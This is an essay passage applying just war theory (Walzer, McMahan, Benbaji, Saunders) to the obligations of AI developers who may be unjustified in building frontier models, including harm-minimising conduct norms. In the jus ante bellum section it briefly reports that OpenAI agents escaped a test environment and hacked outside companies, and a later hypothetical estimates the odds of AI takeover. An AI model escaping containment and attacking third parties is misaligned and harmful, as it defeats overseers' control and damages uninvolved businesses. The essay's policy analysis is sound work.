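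States also added to those rules in 1977, when they adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians. A treaty on how to fight can look like permission to fight, so in the preamble the parties declare that nothing in the Protocol or the Conventions can be taken to legitimise or authorise aggression, or any other use of force that conflicts with the UN Charter. They also reaffirm that the rules apply in all circumstances to everyone they protect, whatever cause each side is fighting for. The drafters of an AI safety law could copy both clauses almost unchanged. Courts can use such a disclaimer to interpret a treaty, but it can't control how the treaty affects governments, and some critics charge that the laws of war have legitimised war anyway.

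### Walzer's case for the moral equality of soldiers

The philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the best-known modern defence of this arrangement. "War is always judged twice," he writes (quoted in The Past's *War Classics*), first for a state's reasons for fighting and then for the means it adopts. Walzer goes further than the law by holding that soldiers on the two sides are moral equals, with an "equal right to kill". In his view, a soldier who follows the rules does not act wrongly merely because his country's war is unjust.

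*The Moral Power of Soldiers to Undertake the Duty of Obedience* (Benbaji, 2011) states separately the two principles that this position combines. The independence principle is that a country's justification for going to war does not affect what its troops may do. The symmetry principle is that troops on both sides have the same permissions and restrictions. Judith Lichtenberg, who learned just war theory from Walzer's work, recalls in *How to judge soldiers whose cause is unjust* that the two ideas went together and that she accepted the first for years without thinking about it.

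Walzer gives several reasons for treating soldiers on both sides as moral equals. He argues that a soldier gives up his right not to be attacked by becoming a danger to other people, which is true of soldiers on both sides. He also argues that soldiers who choose to fight have consented to the contest, roughly as boxers do. Soldiers whom the state forces to fight are more like gladiators, and the crime belongs to whoever forced them. Benbaji adds that ordinary moral opinion supports Walzer, since most people don't think of soldiers in an unjust war as murderers who escape punishment for practical reasons, except perhaps in a case as clear as Nazism.

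McMahan's *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006) opens with the scene in *Henry V* where a soldier says that if the king's cause is wrong, obedience "wipes the crime of it out of us". McMahan points out that the soldier thinks he has committed no crime, not merely that he has an excuse for one. An engineer at an AI company reasons the same way if she leaves it to the board to decide whether the project is permissible and considers her own work blameless as long as she does it carefully.

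### McMahan's attack

McMahan starts from self-defence. If a malicious stranger attacks you and you fight back, you become dangerous to him but keep your right not to be attacked. The same is true of soldiers who defend their country against aggression, so they are innocent in the relevant moral sense. Most people believe it is normally wrong to kill innocent people even for a just goal, and it can hardly be permissible to kill them for an unjust one. A soldier without a just cause therefore does wrong by fighting at all, however carefully he keeps to the rules. If that is right, the two sides can't have an equal moral permission to fight.

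Comparing soldiers to boxers, who consent to being hit, does not show that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill. A young Pole who rushes to enlist when the Nazis invade has not agreed to let them kill him. McMahan suggests that such a soldier wears a uniform to uphold a convention that keeps fire away from civilians, much as a parent might draw a predator towards herself and away from her child. Even real consent would not make the killing permissible, since it is generally wrong to kill a man in a duel that he agreed to fight. An unjust war also harms people off the battlefield, who are not bound by any agreement between soldiers.

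Coercion fails for a different reason. If someone threatens to kill you unless you fight a stranger to the death, the threat may excuse you to some degree, but it doesn't give you a right to kill him. McMahan allows that gladiators could be an exception. Both would die if they refused to fight, but one would survive if they fought, so each had reason to want the fight. Soldiers are almost never in that position, because their own commanders will not kill all of them for refusing.

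A subtler argument appeals to what soldiers *would* agree to before they knew which side of a future war they would be on. They might choose rules that let everyone fight, since they would want to defend themselves whichever side they were on. McMahan replies that they would have more reason to choose a rule that required them to find out whether their cause was just, and to fight only if they could reasonably believe that it was. That rule would lead to fewer unjust wars and fewer soldiers' deaths.

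His objections largely apply to AI as well. If every frontier company accepted the risks of racing the others, that agreement might settle what the companies owe one another, but not what they owe everyone else. If companies had to choose rules before knowing which of them would be careful and which reckless, "build only if you can reasonably believe that you are justified" would serve them better than "anyone may build".

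### Why McMahan would keep equal legal rules

McMahan nevertheless thinks the law should, for now, treat soldiers on both sides alike. Law, unlike morality, is something people design to serve a purpose, so it has to take into account how people will behave under it.

Most soldiers believe their war is just, including most who are mistaken. A state fighting an unjust war can keep calling it just, because no authority is in a position to correct it. So if the law gave special permissions to the side with the just cause, both sides would claim them, and the law would no longer restrain the side that most needed restraint.

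McMahan's example is the protection of civilians. He thinks it possible that some civilians are so responsible for an unjust war that the defending side could, on rare occasions, be morally justified in killing them, but that a law permitting this would be disastrous. Soldiers on the unjust side would claim the permission too, probably more often than those on the just side, and soldiers on the just side would use it more often than they were entitled to. The law should therefore forbid such attacks to everyone, even though it will sometimes forbid a soldier on the just side to do what is morally right. Similarly, an AI company that really was justified in proceeding might have to accept a stricter rule than its own case required, because its rivals would abuse any exemption.

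McMahan has more difficulty justifying why the law should also let unjust soldiers kill just ones without penalty, which on his view is a serious violation of rights. He rejects the idea that good consequences excuse murder, so he needs to explain how he can support a law that permits a form of it. He answers that passing such a law is unlike committing a murder to prevent other murders, because the lawmaker only creates the conditions in which people will predictably violate fewer rights. He rightly concedes that more needs to be said, since whoever grants the permission also bears some responsibility for how soldiers use it.

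McMahan sees equal legal rules for both sides as a response to the lack of a trusted judge, and he does not want them to be permanent. He proposes an impartial international court that would rule on whether wars are just while they are in progress, or even before they begin. Soldiers could then look to its judgments for guidance, which would reduce the main obstacle to treating the two sides differently.

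### The contractual defence

Yitzhak Benbaji accepts much of this criticism. He agrees that soldiers would have no right to fight in unjust wars without an agreement between them, and that self-defence can't explain their equality. But he thinks an agreement can explain it. His argument depends on four claims.

- Mutual benefit: equal rules protect the people and decent states they govern better than unequal rules would.
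- Fairness: the rules don't create or preserve unfair inequalities of power or welfare.
- Consent: by taking on the role of a soldier, people accept rules that allow enemy soldiers to kill them.
- Waiver: if the other three claims are true, soldiers who take on the role give up their moral right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers.

The case for mutual benefit begins with a world that everyone would prefer, in which all states disarm. That world is out of reach because each state would most like to keep its own army while the others gave up theirs, and no authority can ensure compliance. The next best arrangement is for states to resist aggression themselves, which Benbaji thinks requires obedient armies. If soldiers had to judge each war before fighting, aggressive governments would put more effort into deceiving them. Governments with a just cause would also have to spend time and money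 on persuasion, and deterrent threats would become less credible. Benbaji calls these points speculative, but argues that McMahan's belief in the benefits of unequal rules is no better supported.

Two comparisons support Benbaji's other claims. He judges the rules of war as one might judge a speed limit. Some people will die under a limit of seventy miles an hour who would have lived under a limit of forty, but all of them might have chosen the higher limit in advance, when they knew only the odds. The second comparison is with marriage. A couple who privately believe that marriage can't be ended still accept its legal rules, including divorce, when they marry. Similarly, a soldier's private thoughts about his uniform don't settle what he has agreed to.

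Benbaji and Daniel Statman develop the view at book length in *War by Agreement* (2019), where the main parties to the contract are states that sign treaties on behalf of their citizens. One objection is that a contract lapses when one side breaks it, so an army that killed prisoners would free its enemy to do the same. According to a review of the book, they reply that the contract itself sets the consequences of a breach. The injured side gains limited rights to retaliate, and the other rules stay in force.

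The reviewer's main objection is that it is unclear how an authoritarian leader's signature on a treaty could waive the rights to life of citizens who never authorised him to sign. If the signature counts only when decent citizens would have agreed to the treaty themselves, the country would be bound whether or not its leader signed, so the actual agreement would not explain why it is bound.

AI companies are in an even weaker position. A company might borrow Benbaji's argument and say that a general halt is unattainable, so the next best arrangement is for all companies to build under common rules, which would make it morally permissible for each to build. But it would have to show that the arrangement benefits the public as well as the companies, and that the public has accepted it. Benbaji sets aside the corresponding problem in war, because his 2011 argument covers only what soldiers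 may do to one another, though he believes that civilians are also part of the bargain. He quotes the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's warning that outsiders to a cooperative arrangement may be owed much more than insiders. A halt may also be unattainable partly because the company itself refuses to join one, in which case its appeal to the next best arrangement depends on its own choice.

### Permissions, prohibitions and legal treatment

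Writers on war often describe soldiers as "equal", which conflates three claims. The table shows where each participant in the debate stands on them.

| Claim | Meaning in war | Who accepts it | Do conduct norms for unjustified developers need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal permissions | Soldiers on both sides have the same moral right to fight | Walzer and Benbaji; McMahan rejects it | No |
| Equal prohibitions | Neither side may attack civilians or kill prisoners | Walzer and Benbaji; McMahan accepts it as law | Yes |
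| Equal legal treatment | Courts apply the same rules without asking which side was in the right | Walzer and Benbaji; McMahan, for the present | Yes, but without immunity for the activity itself |

A person can reject equal permissions and still accept the prohibitions. Seth Lazar notes in *The Morality and Law of War* that most of Walzer's critics deny that soldiers are moral equals but still support the immunity of civilians.

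Conduct norms for developers work the same way. A rule that nobody may train a model of this kind without guarding it against theft doesn't imply that anyone may train a guarded one, just as a ban on killing prisoners doesn't entitle an invader to capture them. Critics and companies can therefore support the same rule while disagreeing about whether companies may train such models at all.

Applying the same rules to anyone who trains a high-risk model, whether or not the project is justified, makes the prohibitions enforceable. If a regulator had to prove that a company's whole enterprise was unjustified before penalising it for poor security, every case about a missing safeguard would become a dispute about rivals, China and the odds of extinction.

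In war, however, equal treatment also gives soldiers on the unjust side immunity from prosecution merely for having fought, which is the part McMahan finds hardest to defend. One practical reason for the immunity is that a soldier who expected to hang for fighting would have little to lose by killing his prisoners. Rules of conduct for developers don't require a similar immunity. A law could punish a company both for continuing development and for omitting safeguards, as long as the penalty for continuing was low enough that omitting the safeguards could still increase the company's punishment.

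### Where the comparison with AI developers holds

Walzer, McMahan, Benbaji and Statman write about soldiers and states. Applying their arguments to AI companies requires an analogy, which holds better in some places than in others.

The analogy with war is strongest on the lack of an accepted judge. Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether its work is justified, just as two governments at war do, and each developer sees itself as the responsible one. McMahan's reason for equal rules therefore applies directly. If a law excused the most careful company from an expensive test, on the theory that everyone is safer when that company leads, every company would claim to be the most careful. But this reason is more temporary here than in war, because companies, unlike states, have a government above them. A legislature could decide whether firms in its territory may do this work, or create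 a licensing body to decide case by case. The lack of a judge would then no longer be a reason for equal rules within that country, though it would still be one between countries.

Reciprocity fits AI developers less well. An army that treats its prisoners well can hope that the enemy will do the same, and it can threaten retaliation if the enemy does not. AI companies do resemble Benbaji's states in that each would find it easier to slow down if the others did too. But one company's safeguards mainly benefit the public, and a rival shares that benefit whether or not it adopts any safeguards itself. A rival that skips a safeguard also gains speed. Retaliating in kind would make no sense, because answering a competitor's carelessness with more carelessness would only put the same people in greater danger. Rules for developers therefore need someone other than their competitors to enforce them,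 and they can't be conditional on everyone else's compliance, as some rights in *War by Agreement* are.

The victims are also harder to identify. A court can establish that a particular guard shot a particular prisoner, but a skipped test may harm nobody or everybody. The laws of war allow armies to attack enemy soldiers but not civilians, and almost everyone a frontier developer endangers is in the position of a civilian. The closest parallel is the rules on unintended harm to civilians, which require an army to take precautions and avoid excessive harm. McMahan argues separately that soldiers without a just cause can't meet the second requirement. A rule for developers will usually have to specify an act, such as a test or a security measure, because an investigator can check whether the company did it without first finding a victim.

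Individual soldiers have excuses that companies lack. A conscript may have been threatened or lied to, and he had no say in the decision to go to war. A company's leaders decide whether to build a model and how to build it, so they fill the roles of the government that starts the war and the general who fights it. International law can hold a leader responsible for both aggression and war crimes, and a company's leaders could similarly answer for both decisions. Their employees are closer to soldiers, but they can resign without facing a court martial, and many know a good deal about the risks. McMahan also considers the argument that soldiers should obey because an army can't protect its country if each of them follows his own judgement. That argument applies only to an institution with a morally important purpose that would fail without obedience. The critics dispute, among other things,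 whether a frontier AI company is such an institution.

Finally, the rules on fighting cover a period that both sides expect to end, and prisoners eventually go home. *Does war have rules?* also describes *jus post bellum*, the principles for the end of a war, which start from the idea that the purpose of any conflict is a return to peace. On this view, conduct that makes peace harder to reach works against the purpose of the war. AI development has no such expected end. A conduct norm that critics accepted as a stopgap could stay in force for decades without anyone having decided that the work should continue. The people who write such rules would have to set an end themselves, such as an expiry date for the rules or a finding that would require work to stop. They could also forbid steps that would make stopping harder later, such as publishing a model's weights.

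### Just preparation for war

Building frontier AI is in some ways more like arming for a war than fighting one. Some philosophers and theologians have proposed a further set of principles, *jus ante bellum*, for just preparation for war. Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025), traces its central question to the philosopher Harry van der Linden, who asked how states should prepare for conflict so that they start, fight and end wars only justly. Lubin sorts preparation into four categories: developing and stockpiling arms, positioning forces, gathering intelligence, and training troops. He worries that engineers settle questions of law and value when they design a weapon, long before anyone uses it, while most of the law responds only after the harm is done.

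The idea is still unsettled. Lubin acknowledges that different writers use the term for different things, and he cites another scholar, Roger Wertheimer, who complains that some of them began with policies they wanted to promote and then called them principles. Lubin also finds that current law as a whole regulates preparation for war only to a limited and insufficient extent. Additional Protocol I is a rare example of a treaty on wartime conduct that also applies at the design stage, because it requires a state to review whether a new weapon could be used lawfully.

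In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic apply the idea to weapons that use AI to help select targets. They argue that a state must test such a weapon rigorously before deploying it, and must develop it in a way that doesn't frighten other states into deploying their own weapons untested.

The testing they describe continues throughout the weapon's life. A state should repeat parts of it when troops take the weapon into a new environment, and should introduce the weapon gradually, starting with the less risky functions. It should also compare the weapon with alternatives that don't use AI, so that it can still choose to leave AI out.

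The other duty they propose concerns what they call the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe. They argue that AI makes this worse because outsiders cannot see a weapon's software, and it improves so quickly that estimates of a rival's strength are soon out of date. They advise governments to commit publicly to testing, tell others how they test without revealing the technical details, and perhaps allow some inspection. They also advise governments not to boast of a decisive advantage or announce an "arms race".

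This duty has no close counterpart in the rules on fighting, but it suits AI companies well, because a developer that is careful with its own models can still add to the danger by pushing its competitors to hurry. A rule based on this duty would cover what a company does in its own laboratories, how it announces its progress, and what it tells its rivals about its safeguards.

Regan and Davidovic hold that a state is justified in developing these weapons to protect its population, so their duties are conditions on permitted work. Applying those duties to an unjustified developer requires dropping that premise. Regan and Davidovic also place the main safeguard just before deployment, which would often be too late for a frontier model. The OpenAI agents that hacked outside companies in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered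 them.

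## What harm-minimising rules can require

Philosophers usually apply two tests to harm that someone causes in pursuit of a goal. Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) defines both for war. An act fails the proportionality test if the harm it does, especially to civilians, is excessive relative to the military benefit. It fails the necessity test if the soldiers could have gained the same benefit with less harm. An AI developer fails the necessity test if it could train the same model more safely, and the proportionality test if the model is not worth the remaining risk. Both tests refer to a goal, but the unjustified developer has, by assumption, no goal that justifies the risk it imposes.

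In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan complains that writers on international law often confuse the tests of necessity and proportionality, and he gives an example to separate them. A soldier fighting for an unjust cause is about to launch a weapon that will kill 1,000 of his opponents. They can stop him with a weapon that injures him briefly or with one that leaves him in pain for life. The crueller weapon is proportionate, since saving 1,000 lives outweighs one man's pain, but it is unnecessary. We can judge it unnecessary without deciding what the 1,000 lives are worth, because both weapons save them. For the same reason, necessity is easier than proportionality to apply to a wrongdoer.

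### Why proportionality fails without a just aim

McMahan (2013), in *War Crimes and Immoral Action in War*, objects that the military advantage in the legal test of proportionality has no value apart from what victory would achieve. If victory would be unjust, an advantage only brings a bad outcome closer, and one bad effect can't make up for another. McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004) gives the example of a Nazi soldier who can't weigh the people he kills against a Nazi victory without deciding what that victory is worth, and who is mistaken if he thinks it is worth a great deal.

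McMahan thinks a wrongdoer's gains should not count when weighing the harm done to innocent people, because only impartially good effects can offset that harm. His example is a young man who kills his elderly uncle for an inheritance and causes his aunt great grief. If the nephew's gain counted, it might outweigh the harm to his uncle and aunt and make the murder "proportionate", though the murder would still be wrong because it violates the uncle's right not to be killed. McMahan's *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014) applies the same point to an aggressor's gains from aggression. A company's profit from unjustified work looks like a gain of this kind.

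There are exceptions, such as when soldiers on the just side are about to massacre civilians. Soldiers on the unjust side may then use force to stop them, and the harm they do can be proportionate to the lives they save. McMahan adds the condition that the unjust side could not have prevented the massacre by surrendering. An unjustified developer might similarly use its model to repair software that a rival's model was about to attack. The repair would do real good, but it would not excuse the developer for continuing if stopping would have removed the danger just as well.

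Unlike aggressors, AI developers have some good aims. A cure for cancer is impartially good, even if the company that finds it had no right to take the risks it took. McMahan sets out three ways to treat the good effects of wrongful conduct. On the first, the question of proportionality does not arise. On the second, the good effects count but make no difference, because the act is wrong on other grounds. On the third, they can justify the act as the lesser evil if they outweigh the harm by a substantial margin. Developers will prefer the third view, but a developer that meets this condition is justified, and the assumption here is that the developer does not meet it. Asking whether its project is proportionate just repeats the question of whether the project is permissible.

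Applying the proportionality test to single steps, such as one training run, changes the comparison. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war explains, the alternative to a whole war is not fighting it, whereas the alternative to one attack is leaving out that attack while the war goes on. Similarly, a developer could find every training run proportionate compared with skipping it, even though the project as a whole is disproportionate. McMahan finds the same oddity in the traditional theory of war, under which a war can be disproportionate even if every act in it is proportionate, because the war is weighed against its just cause and each act against military advantage. A company does something similar if it defends its existence by the benefits to humanity but judges each new model by its lead over competitors.

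McMahan looks for a version of proportionality that a court could apply to both sides, and rejects every one he considers. One version weighs the harm against whatever good the soldiers could most reasonably believe they were doing. Early in the Iraq war, for example, American soldiers could reasonably have believed that they were removing weapons of mass destruction. This version works if the mistake is factual, such as a developer's false belief that a reckless rival is a month behind. It fails if the mistake is moral. A developer that thinks it may risk strangers' lives for those strangers' own good would be weighing the risk against a benefit it has no right to pursue in that way.

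Another version pairs a scale of contribution to victory with a scale of civilian deaths, and allows more deaths the more an act contributes. A regulator could likewise allow more risk for a larger gain in a model's capability. McMahan objects that if victory has no value, the maximum number of deaths is arbitrary. The rule would also allow as many deaths for winning the Falklands War as for defeating the Nazis. A regulator can still set a ceiling on risk, but it should not claim that the model's value justifies that much risk.

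### What necessity still requires

Necessity can be judged without deciding how much a model is worth. Even if nobody should be training the model, training it behind weak security is worse than training it behind strong security, and its value is the same either way. McMahan compares the rule to one that forbids burglars to burn down a house and kill the people in it, even to get rid of fingerprints and witnesses. In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, he also describes a real code of this sort, which he learned of from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the 1930s, bandits held up a boat carrying Parfit's mother along a Chinese river. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring.

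How much the rule requires depends on who must bear the burden of reducing harm. If the wrongdoer must avoid harm only when doing so requires no sacrifice from him, the rule forbids only gratuitous harm. McMahan thinks the principle becomes substantial only if it sometimes requires soldiers to accept more danger to spare civilians. In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, he holds that soldiers with unjust aims can't be permitted to kill additional civilians to make fighting less dangerous for themselves.

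For AI, this makes an unjustified developer's duties stricter than a justified one's. A justified company could argue that a safeguard would delay a valuable medicine and that some patients would die waiting. An unjustified company can't argue that a safeguard would make it lose its lead, since it ought to give up the lead anyway, and it can stop development if it finds the safeguards too expensive.

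A developer can weaken the necessity test by describing its goal narrowly. If the goal is to train a model that can do this kind of research, there is room for months of testing. If the developer adds that it must finish before a competitor does, that room disappears, and skipping almost any test counts as necessary. The people who write the rules, rather than the developer, therefore have to define the goal as a technical result with no deadline. Even then the constraint is weak, as McMahan stresses. It permits any harm that the wrongful goal actually requires, whereas morality permits harm to innocent people only for a goal that can justify it.

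### Ranking harms against each other

Comparing harms with one another also doesn't require a just aim. Killing ten people is worse than killing one, whatever the killer wants, and the comparison can include factors other than numbers. In *Sparing Civilians*, Lazar (2015) defends the common belief that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers. In an article from the same year, he argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the person was innocent. By similar reasoning, a developer that released a model after ignoring signs of danger would act worse than one that had tested its model thoroughly and found no such signs, even if both models did the same damage.

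However, a ranking of wrongs can be used to argue that some of them are permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes an argument some philosophers make from the premise that killing innocent soldiers is less seriously wrong than killing innocent civilians. Because a less serious wrong needs less good to justify it, they reason, soldiers on the unjust side may more often be permitted to fight. This reasoning works only if there is some good to weigh against the wrong, and unjustified development, by assumption, does not do enough good to justify the harm it risks.

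Rule-makers also need to decide which harms to reduce. Many people hold that the laws of war should minimise violence. McMahan thinks they should minimise *wrongful* violence, counting violations of rights according to their importance. A defender may do more harm than he prevents if the harm falls on the attackers. The equivalent view for AI is that a company's losses count for less than the danger to bystanders. A rule that cost shareholders billions to spare the public a small risk of death could be right, because shareholders have no claim to profits that depend on endangering other people without justification.

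### Less harm than what?

An instruction to minimise harm is incomplete without a baseline against which to compare the developer's conduct. Philosophers have tried to define the baseline for going to war. It could be what the state would most likely have done instead, or what it would most likely have done among its *permissible* options. Hurka suggests the permissible option with the least good results. McMahan thinks there are decisive objections to all three. He credits Ben Bronner with convincing him that there is probably no general formula, because different cases call for different comparisons.

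In the invented case described earlier, a company enters a field where rivals alone create a 10% risk of catastrophe. In this version, the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people.

| Situation | Total risk | Change from a careless entrant | Change from no entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals alone | 10% | –2 points | None |
| A careless company enters | 12% | None | +2 points |
| A careful company enters | 11% | –1 point | +1 point |

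Each percentage point of risk represents 80 million expected deaths. The careful company's entry raises the risk from 10% to 11%, which adds 80 million expected deaths, but a careless entrant would have raised it to 12%, so the company's care saves 80 million lives in expectation. The conduct norm relies on the comparison with careless entry, while the question of whether the company may enter at all depends on the comparison with staying out.

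Suppose that a careful entrant would lower the total risk from 10% to 9%, perhaps by giving its rivals better safety methods. The company would then be claiming that its entry is justified as a kind of rescue, and that claim might still fail. Most people think it is harder to justify harming someone than letting someone come to harm, so, as McMahan explains, a person who harms the innocent as the lesser evil must prevent *substantially* more harm than he causes. It is debatable whether one percentage point is enough, and the public has not agreed to the exchange.

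The company's own past also complicates the comparison. Suppose the risk is 9% if the company stays and 10% if it leaves now, but would have been 8% if it had never entered the field. The difference arises because its earlier models made rivals hurry. The company might then be right to stay even though it was wrong to enter, but it could hardly take credit for reducing a danger it had helped to create.

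A company can also make its conduct look better by choosing a bad baseline, for example by drawing up a reckless plan and then taking credit for following a more moderate one. Rule-makers can prevent this by using the safest known way of doing the same work as the baseline, and treating every shortfall from it as a breach that the company must explain.

A limit on each company's marginal risk can still allow a high total risk when several companies rely on it. Suppose, in another invented case, that five developers each independently impose a 2% risk of catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90.4%, so the total risk is about 9.6%. If one developer withdrew, the total would fall to about 7.8%, so each developer's marginal risk is about 1.8%. A rule that allowed any developer to proceed with a marginal risk below 2% would therefore allow all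 five to proceed, despite the total risk of about 9.6%.

The excuse gets stronger as more developers join and the total risk rises. With fifty such developers, the total risk would be about 64%, but each one's marginal risk would be only about 0.7%, since the others would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. The marginal risk can even be zero. If the five developers all use one training method, and there is a 10% chance that the method leads to disaster no matter who uses it, then any one of them withdrawing makes no difference. If three people shoot a man in the head at the same moment, each can likewise say that he would have died anyway, but nobody would conclude that they did nothing wrong.

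A conduct norm should therefore limit each developer's absolute risk, and someone has to add up the risks across the industry. If five equal and independent developers are to keep the total to 1%, each can impose no more than about 0.2%. If a sixth joined, the limit for each would fall to about 0.17%. No company can set such a limit for itself without knowing how many others there are and what they are doing. This matters in practice because some companies' safety frameworks let them take their competitors' conduct into account.

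### Kinds of constraint

Rules for how developers work can do several different things, and most of these do not require the work to have a good aim.

| What the constraint does | Examples | Does it depend on the aim being good? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces the hazard | Guard the model against theft; test it before staff rely on it | No, unless the required level of care comes from weighing the project's costs and benefits |
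| Keeps stopping possible | Keep the model's weights private; write down stopping conditions | No, and it matters most if the aim is bad |
| Informs those at risk | Publish risk estimates and accidents; let staff speak freely | No, because people have a claim to know who is endangering them |
| Avoids worsening the race | Don't exaggerate a lead; share safety methods with rivals | No, but an exception for a company that "must win" would |
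| Refrains from obstructing regulation | Don't lobby to block oversight | No |
| Submits to outside judgement | Give independent reviewers access and the power to halt work | No, because the reviewers can also decide whether the aim is good |
| Repairs harm | Help victims; set money aside in advance | No, because the duty comes from having caused the harm |

Measures that reduce the hazard are the most familiar, but also the most open to the licensing objection, because they can make a project look respectable. Measures that keep it possible to stop do not have this drawback. A developer makes stopping harder when it signs contracts that it can meet only by training a larger model, or when it encourages hospitals and power companies to depend on a system that it may have to switch off. Even a company that is confident in its project has reason to avoid these steps, since it could be wrong.

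Informing the public can help people take precautions, move their money, vote or protest, even when nobody consults them about the project. A developer may withhold technical details that would help thieves or help competitors build the same system. This doesn't justify concealing how likely its own staff think a disaster is, because nobody could use that estimate to build a model.

A developer that defends its work by pointing to rivals has a particular reason not to obstruct regulation. It says it would stop if the others did, and the law is the most obvious way to make them stop. It can object to a badly drafted bill, but opposing every binding limit undermines its excuse.

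Unlike the other constraints, outside review can address whether the project should go ahead at all. A reviewer who may only check safeguards against the company's plan must approve even a project that should not exist, as long as its safeguards match the plan. Power to order the company to stop would also let the reviewer enforce the duty to stop. The company should therefore not decide how far the reviewer's authority extends.

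A duty to repair harm is no use after extinction, but it still applies to smaller harms, such as a hacked business or a leaked database. The law can require companies to set aside money for those repairs before the damage occurs.

### William Saunders's principles

William Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) sets out rules of this type, which require anyone who does something dangerous to at least do certain other things. Saunders wrote the essay after resigning from OpenAI, where he spent three years on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than their makers. He imagines himself as a Manhattan Project physicist, who might have joined to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first and then stayed after that danger had passed. He looks for rules that would help even people who are mistaken about their situation or misled by colleagues, so the rules suit a developer that wrongly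 believes it is justified. He doesn't assume that all the work is wrong, and some of his eight principles are more about whether to proceed than how to behave while proceeding.

Saunders's first principle is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority possible in the circumstances. The Manhattan Project was kept secret from most of Congress, which he thinks a government should do only in exceptional cases. At the very least, he wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision. He doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about what might go wrong. One reader replied that a developer who answers to "the public" ends up answering to its most confused members, and that a small, trusted body whose work is transparent would judge better. Another prioritised informing people over seeking their authority. Saunders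 conceded that the principle was underdefined and said he had become less optimistic about it.

The second principle is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. This is a proportionality test, and an unjustified developer fails it by assumption. But Saunders also sets requirements for gathering and checking the evidence, and these can bind a developer that believes it would pass. The developer must count the costs to outsiders, examine the benefits as rigorously as the risks, and let independent reviewers check the result. He ranks the possible evidence from mathematical proof, which he thinks is out of reach for AI, down to "vibes", meaning that people have used the system a little and it seems fine. At one of the lower levels, a system has behaved dangerously and its makers have patched it without understanding the cause. Saunders considers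 this unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible, because nobody knows how many similar faults remain.

### The dispute over a tenfold margin

Saunders also wanted the benefits to exceed the costs by a wide margin. In his view, benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not justify a serious risk, but benefits of ten times the costs might, if the developer was confident that its estimates were not wrong by a factor of ten. If a developer put the benefits at ten times the costs but had underestimated the costs tenfold, the benefits would only equal the costs.

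One reader objected that the tenfold margin would cripple any honest developer. The reader argued that companies protected their algorithmic secrets poorly, and so already imposed a large risk that someone would steal and misuse them. To show benefits ten times as great as that risk, a responsible company would have to spend so much on security that no such company would exist. The reader allowed that a rule could be crippling and still be right, but also gave a hypothetical case in which an American government project has an 8% chance of leading to an AI takeover and a Chinese project that takes almost no precautions has a 50% chance. The margin would stop the American project even if independent experts confirmed these figures.

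The objection depends on whether the American project would replace the Chinese one, which the example doesn't say. If it did, the risk would fall from 50% to 8%, and a rule against the American project would be hard to defend. But if both projects went ahead and their risks were independent, the total risk would be 1 – (0.92 × 0.5), or 54%. The American project would then add four percentage points of risk without reducing the risk from the Chinese one. No ratio of benefits to harms, whether tenfold or smaller, has a clear meaning until someone has shown that the careful project would stop the careless one.

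Another reader proposed replacing the number with a test based on who had assessed the evidence and what they concluded. The case for a project would be stronger if a large and varied group of people without conflicts of interest had studied the published evidence and mostly agreed that proceeding was best. It would be weaker if the only experts who had seen the evidence worked for the company or had been chosen by the government, or if serious groups still expected disaster.

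Saunders then said that he had mixed up different kinds of decision and no longer endorsed a tenfold margin measured in percentage points of existential risk. He suggested that he might want something closer to a 95% chance that the decision is net positive, after allowing for the developer's own bias. He remained suspicious of anyone who finds that the two sides exactly balance and concludes that the product can ship.

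The new standard is ambiguous. It could mean being 95% sure that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, which is a sensible demand for strong evidence. It could also mean a 95% chance that things turn out well, which a plan with a 5% chance of killing everyone could meet. The tenfold margin at least took the size of the harm into account. A workable rule would probably need both a standard of proof and a limit on the absolute risk of catastrophe, applied by someone outside the company.

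### Rules for a race

Four of Saunders's principles cover races. He defines Alice as racing Bob if she does something that would otherwise be bad for other people, and justifies it by saying that it makes her more likely to win and that the world is better off if she wins. She is racing even if Bob doesn't speed up in response. Saunders thinks that, by this definition, anyone at a Western AI company who believes slower development would be better for the world works for a company in a race.

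Saunders's third principle is that a racer needs an exit strategy. The racer should write down the conditions under which it would stop, such as a comfortable lead or a change in its opponent, and plan how to stop. Saunders considers it unrealistic for an AI company to shut down, but the company could instead stop making its models more capable and work on making the existing ones reliable. An unjustified developer has already met the condition for stopping, so writing an exit strategy does not fulfil its duty to stop. The strategy does give employees and outsiders written commitments that they can hold the company to.

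The fourth principle is to keep accurate information about the race. Saunders warns against racing one's own shadow, as the Manhattan Project may have done once Germany was no longer close to a bomb. A competitor that seems close behind may have caught up by copying the leader, and might be unable to overtake. A company that cites China should rely on people who track the construction of Chinese data centres rather than on rough guesses about how fast China could build them. This principle applies whether or not the aim is good, and it bears directly on the developers' favourite excuse, which is that they are in a race.

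Under the fifth principle, a developer must estimate how much worse it would be if its opponent won, and weigh that against the dangers of racing. Saunders fears an authoritarian state with dangerous AI, but he is more afraid of both sides cutting corners. Like the demand for a net benefit, this principle is partly a test of whether the developer may race at all, because a company that makes this comparison honestly may find that it should not.

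The sixth principle is to seriously try alternatives. Negotiating takes fewer resources than racing, and it cannot succeed if a government never tries it. Saunders also suggests making it easier for foreign researchers to immigrate, and competing on safety and reliability instead of raw capability. He even mentions sabotage, citing the Allied operations against heavy-water production in occupied Norway as a precedent, but he does not condone it today or by anyone except a government. Sabotage fits badly with harm-minimising rules, because an attack on a rival's project could provoke a wider conflict.

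### Accountability and leaving

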